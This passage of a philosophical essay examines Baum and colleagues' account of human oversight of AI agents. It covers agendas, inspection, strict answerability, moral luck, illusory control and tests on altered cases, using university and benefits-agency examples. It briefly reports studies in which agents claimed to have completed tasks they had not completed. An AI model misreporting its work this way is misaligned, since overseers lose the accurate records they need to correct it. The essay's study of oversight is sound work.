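An overseer's revisions must also reach the agent. Faas and colleagues redesigned the screens used by tutors who doubted that their comments on a learning assistant made a difference. The new screens made the work more interesting and gave the tutors a stronger sense of community, but the doubts remained. The lecturer was holding back most updates to check the quality of the comments first. This was sensible, but it left the tutors without causal power over the assistant, which a better screen couldn't give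 them.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures by where they occur in the cycle:

| Failure | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda doesn't mention supervision | The head of the group |
| Translation | The system turns "give priority to students" into a rule to accept every student's request | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent sends a manuscript despite the ban | The provider |
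| Inspection | Nobody looks at the pattern of refusals, or the records don't show it | The head, or the provider if the records are inadequate |

This makes it easier to decide what to repair, since rewriting the agenda won't help if the agent ignores it. However, some failures may look like ordinary malfunctions that are nobody's fault. The records can also be false. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which agents reported completing tasks they had not completed. Baum and colleagues conclude that current systems don't seem to meet their account's requirements, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of AI agents until the systems do.

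### Having to answer without being at fault

Suppose the head writes a careful agenda and inspects the results regularly, but the agent still exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Although she has done nothing wrong, Baum and colleagues hold that she has to answer for the harm, which means the people affected can demand an explanation from her.

She might justify what happened by showing that it wasn't wrong, or excuse it by admitting that something went wrong but explaining why it would be unfair to blame her. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame. Baum and colleagues call this responsibility "strict", by analogy with criminal offences that don't require intention, recklessness or negligence.

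The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for an action only if they had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. They had no such opportunity if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. The head had this opportunity whenever she wrote or revised the agenda. His reply is convincing when the demand is mild, such as a demand for an explanation. If a dog slips out of a good collar and knocks someone over, we expect the owner to explain and apologise even if we don't blame them.

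But strict answerability ensures only that somebody owes an explanation, whereas tracing requires somebody who understands the system's effects and their own position. If the head had switched the agent on without reading anything about it, she would still owe her collaborator an answer, though she probably couldn't give a good one. Baum and colleagues do require the head to genuinely write, inspect and revise the agenda, and this work helps to satisfy tracing because it would give her much of the necessary understanding.

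### Luck and the appearance of control

Of two people who write equally careful agendas, one may never receive a request that the agenda fails to cover, while the other receives one in the first week and a student suffers. Baum and colleagues admit that their account doesn't remove this moral luck. The luck now depends on whether the agenda happened to anticipate the cases that arose, rather than on how the agent happened to act in a particular case. They reply that both people are answerable for what happens within their roles, and that excuses can protect the unlucky one from unfair blame. In practice, though, probably only the unlucky one will have to explain anything.

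Tracking depends less on this kind of luck, because it concerns what the agent would do. If the agenda leaves out supervision and no students write that week, the agent harms nobody, but it would have turned away any student who wrote. The lucky person's agent and the unlucky person's agent both fail to respond to the same reason. An inspector could discover this by sending test requests, before any student is harmed.

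A more practical worry is that an organisation could produce an agenda, a schedule of inspections and a record of revisions without changing what its agents do, creating an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues concede that their account doesn't prevent this, but they think it makes the illusion easier to detect, because a real agenda gives reasons instead of a flat list of rules and a real inspection looks for patterns.

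These signs are helpful but easy to fake, since an organisation can write eloquent reasons that its agents never use. Altered cases are a better test here too. An inspector could reverse a priority in a copy of the agenda and check whether the agent's decisions change in a simulated run. The inspector could also give the head the records of a simulated week in which the agent turned away nearly every student, and check whether she responds. If the agent's decisions stay the same and the head does not respond, the documents have no connection to the agent's behaviour.

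### Reasons nobody foresaw

An agent that perfectly follows its agenda responds only to the agenda, which may leave out relevant reasons. For the whole system to track a reason, the agenda has to change when the reason does, and the agent's behavior has to change when the agenda does. If the head revises the agenda once a week, the system can adapt to a new group of students, but not to an emergency that begins and ends between revisions.

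Suppose a student asks for a meeting about her thesis and mentions in the last line of her message that one of the group's collaborators is harassing her. The agenda requires the agent to coordinate meetings with collaborators but doesn't cover harassment, so the agent forwards her message to the man she is complaining about.

Baum and colleagues expect inspection to reveal reasons the agenda missed, and don't claim that anyone can list every reason in advance. Inspection would protect the next student, but the head would discover the problem only after the agent had sent the message.

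Escalation triggers could help sooner if the agent hands over any message that seems unusual. But the agent has to notice that this message is unusual, and most of it looks like an ordinary request. If the agent hands over everything that might be unusual, the head will again have to read her own correspondence. She could instead limit what the agent may do, for example by forbidding it to forward messages from students. This would prevent the harm even if nobody had thought of harassment, but it would make the agent less useful.

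The agent might also recognise the reason without being told, since a capable language model could work out that it should not forward such a complaint. Baum and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kilov and colleagues (2025), in which language models did well on neatly described moral cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details among many irrelevant ones. Newer models may do better, in which case more of the system's responsiveness will come from the agent's own abilities and less from the agenda.

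That would be good for the student but difficult to demonstrate, because nobody can design a test for a reason that nobody has thought of. The head can cover more reasons by asking students, collaborators and administrators to write test cases, since each group will think of situations the others miss. If the agent handles many of these cases well, she has some reason to expect it to handle others, but the evidence is weaker for situations less like the tests.

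Baum and colleagues limit their account to agents that one person supervises, and say that it would need further work to cover agents that an institution supervises. In the benefits agency, legislators, directors and developers would all contribute to the agenda. Before anyone could revise it after an unforeseen case, they would also have to settle who has the authority to do so.

### What oversight can claim

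Sometimes oversight makes a process respond to reasons, and so satisfies tracking, as when a caseworker phones every claimant before a suspension and cancels the suspension if the claimant had a good excuse. If the caseworker also understands the software's limits and knows that claimants can hold them to account, the oversight satisfies tracing too. Both conclusions depend on the agency being able to show that the calls work.

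This requires the overseer to deal with every case before harm occurs and to have enough time to find out what matters. If each call takes ten minutes, 600 calls take 100 hours, so the agency would need 13 caseworkers instead of one.

More often, oversight only helps a system satisfy the conditions. A manager who finds that the software ignores hospital stays might have the developers connect it to hospital records. The software can then respond to this reason even if the manager leaves the agency. Most anticipatory oversight helps in this way, and whether the system then satisfies the conditions depends on how well people did this work.

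Oversight can also supply evidence of tracking. An audit team that only examines past suspensions doesn't change any of them, but tracking has to be demonstrable, so evidence is part of the condition. Software that failed only because nobody had checked it could pass after enough audits and tests on altered cases, without any change to its code.

A report could bring a system under control without changing how claimants are treated, because the people in charge need to know what the system responds to before they can decide where to use it and when to intervene. Without this knowledge, they are relying on luck, even if the results are good.

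The evidence may also be unfavourable. Suppose the agency adds a hospital stay to 100 cases and the software still suspends the payments in 40 of them. The oversight has worked, but it has shown that the software fails to track hospital stays. Until the agency repairs the software or has someone phone the claimants, it should stop suspending payments for missed appointments.
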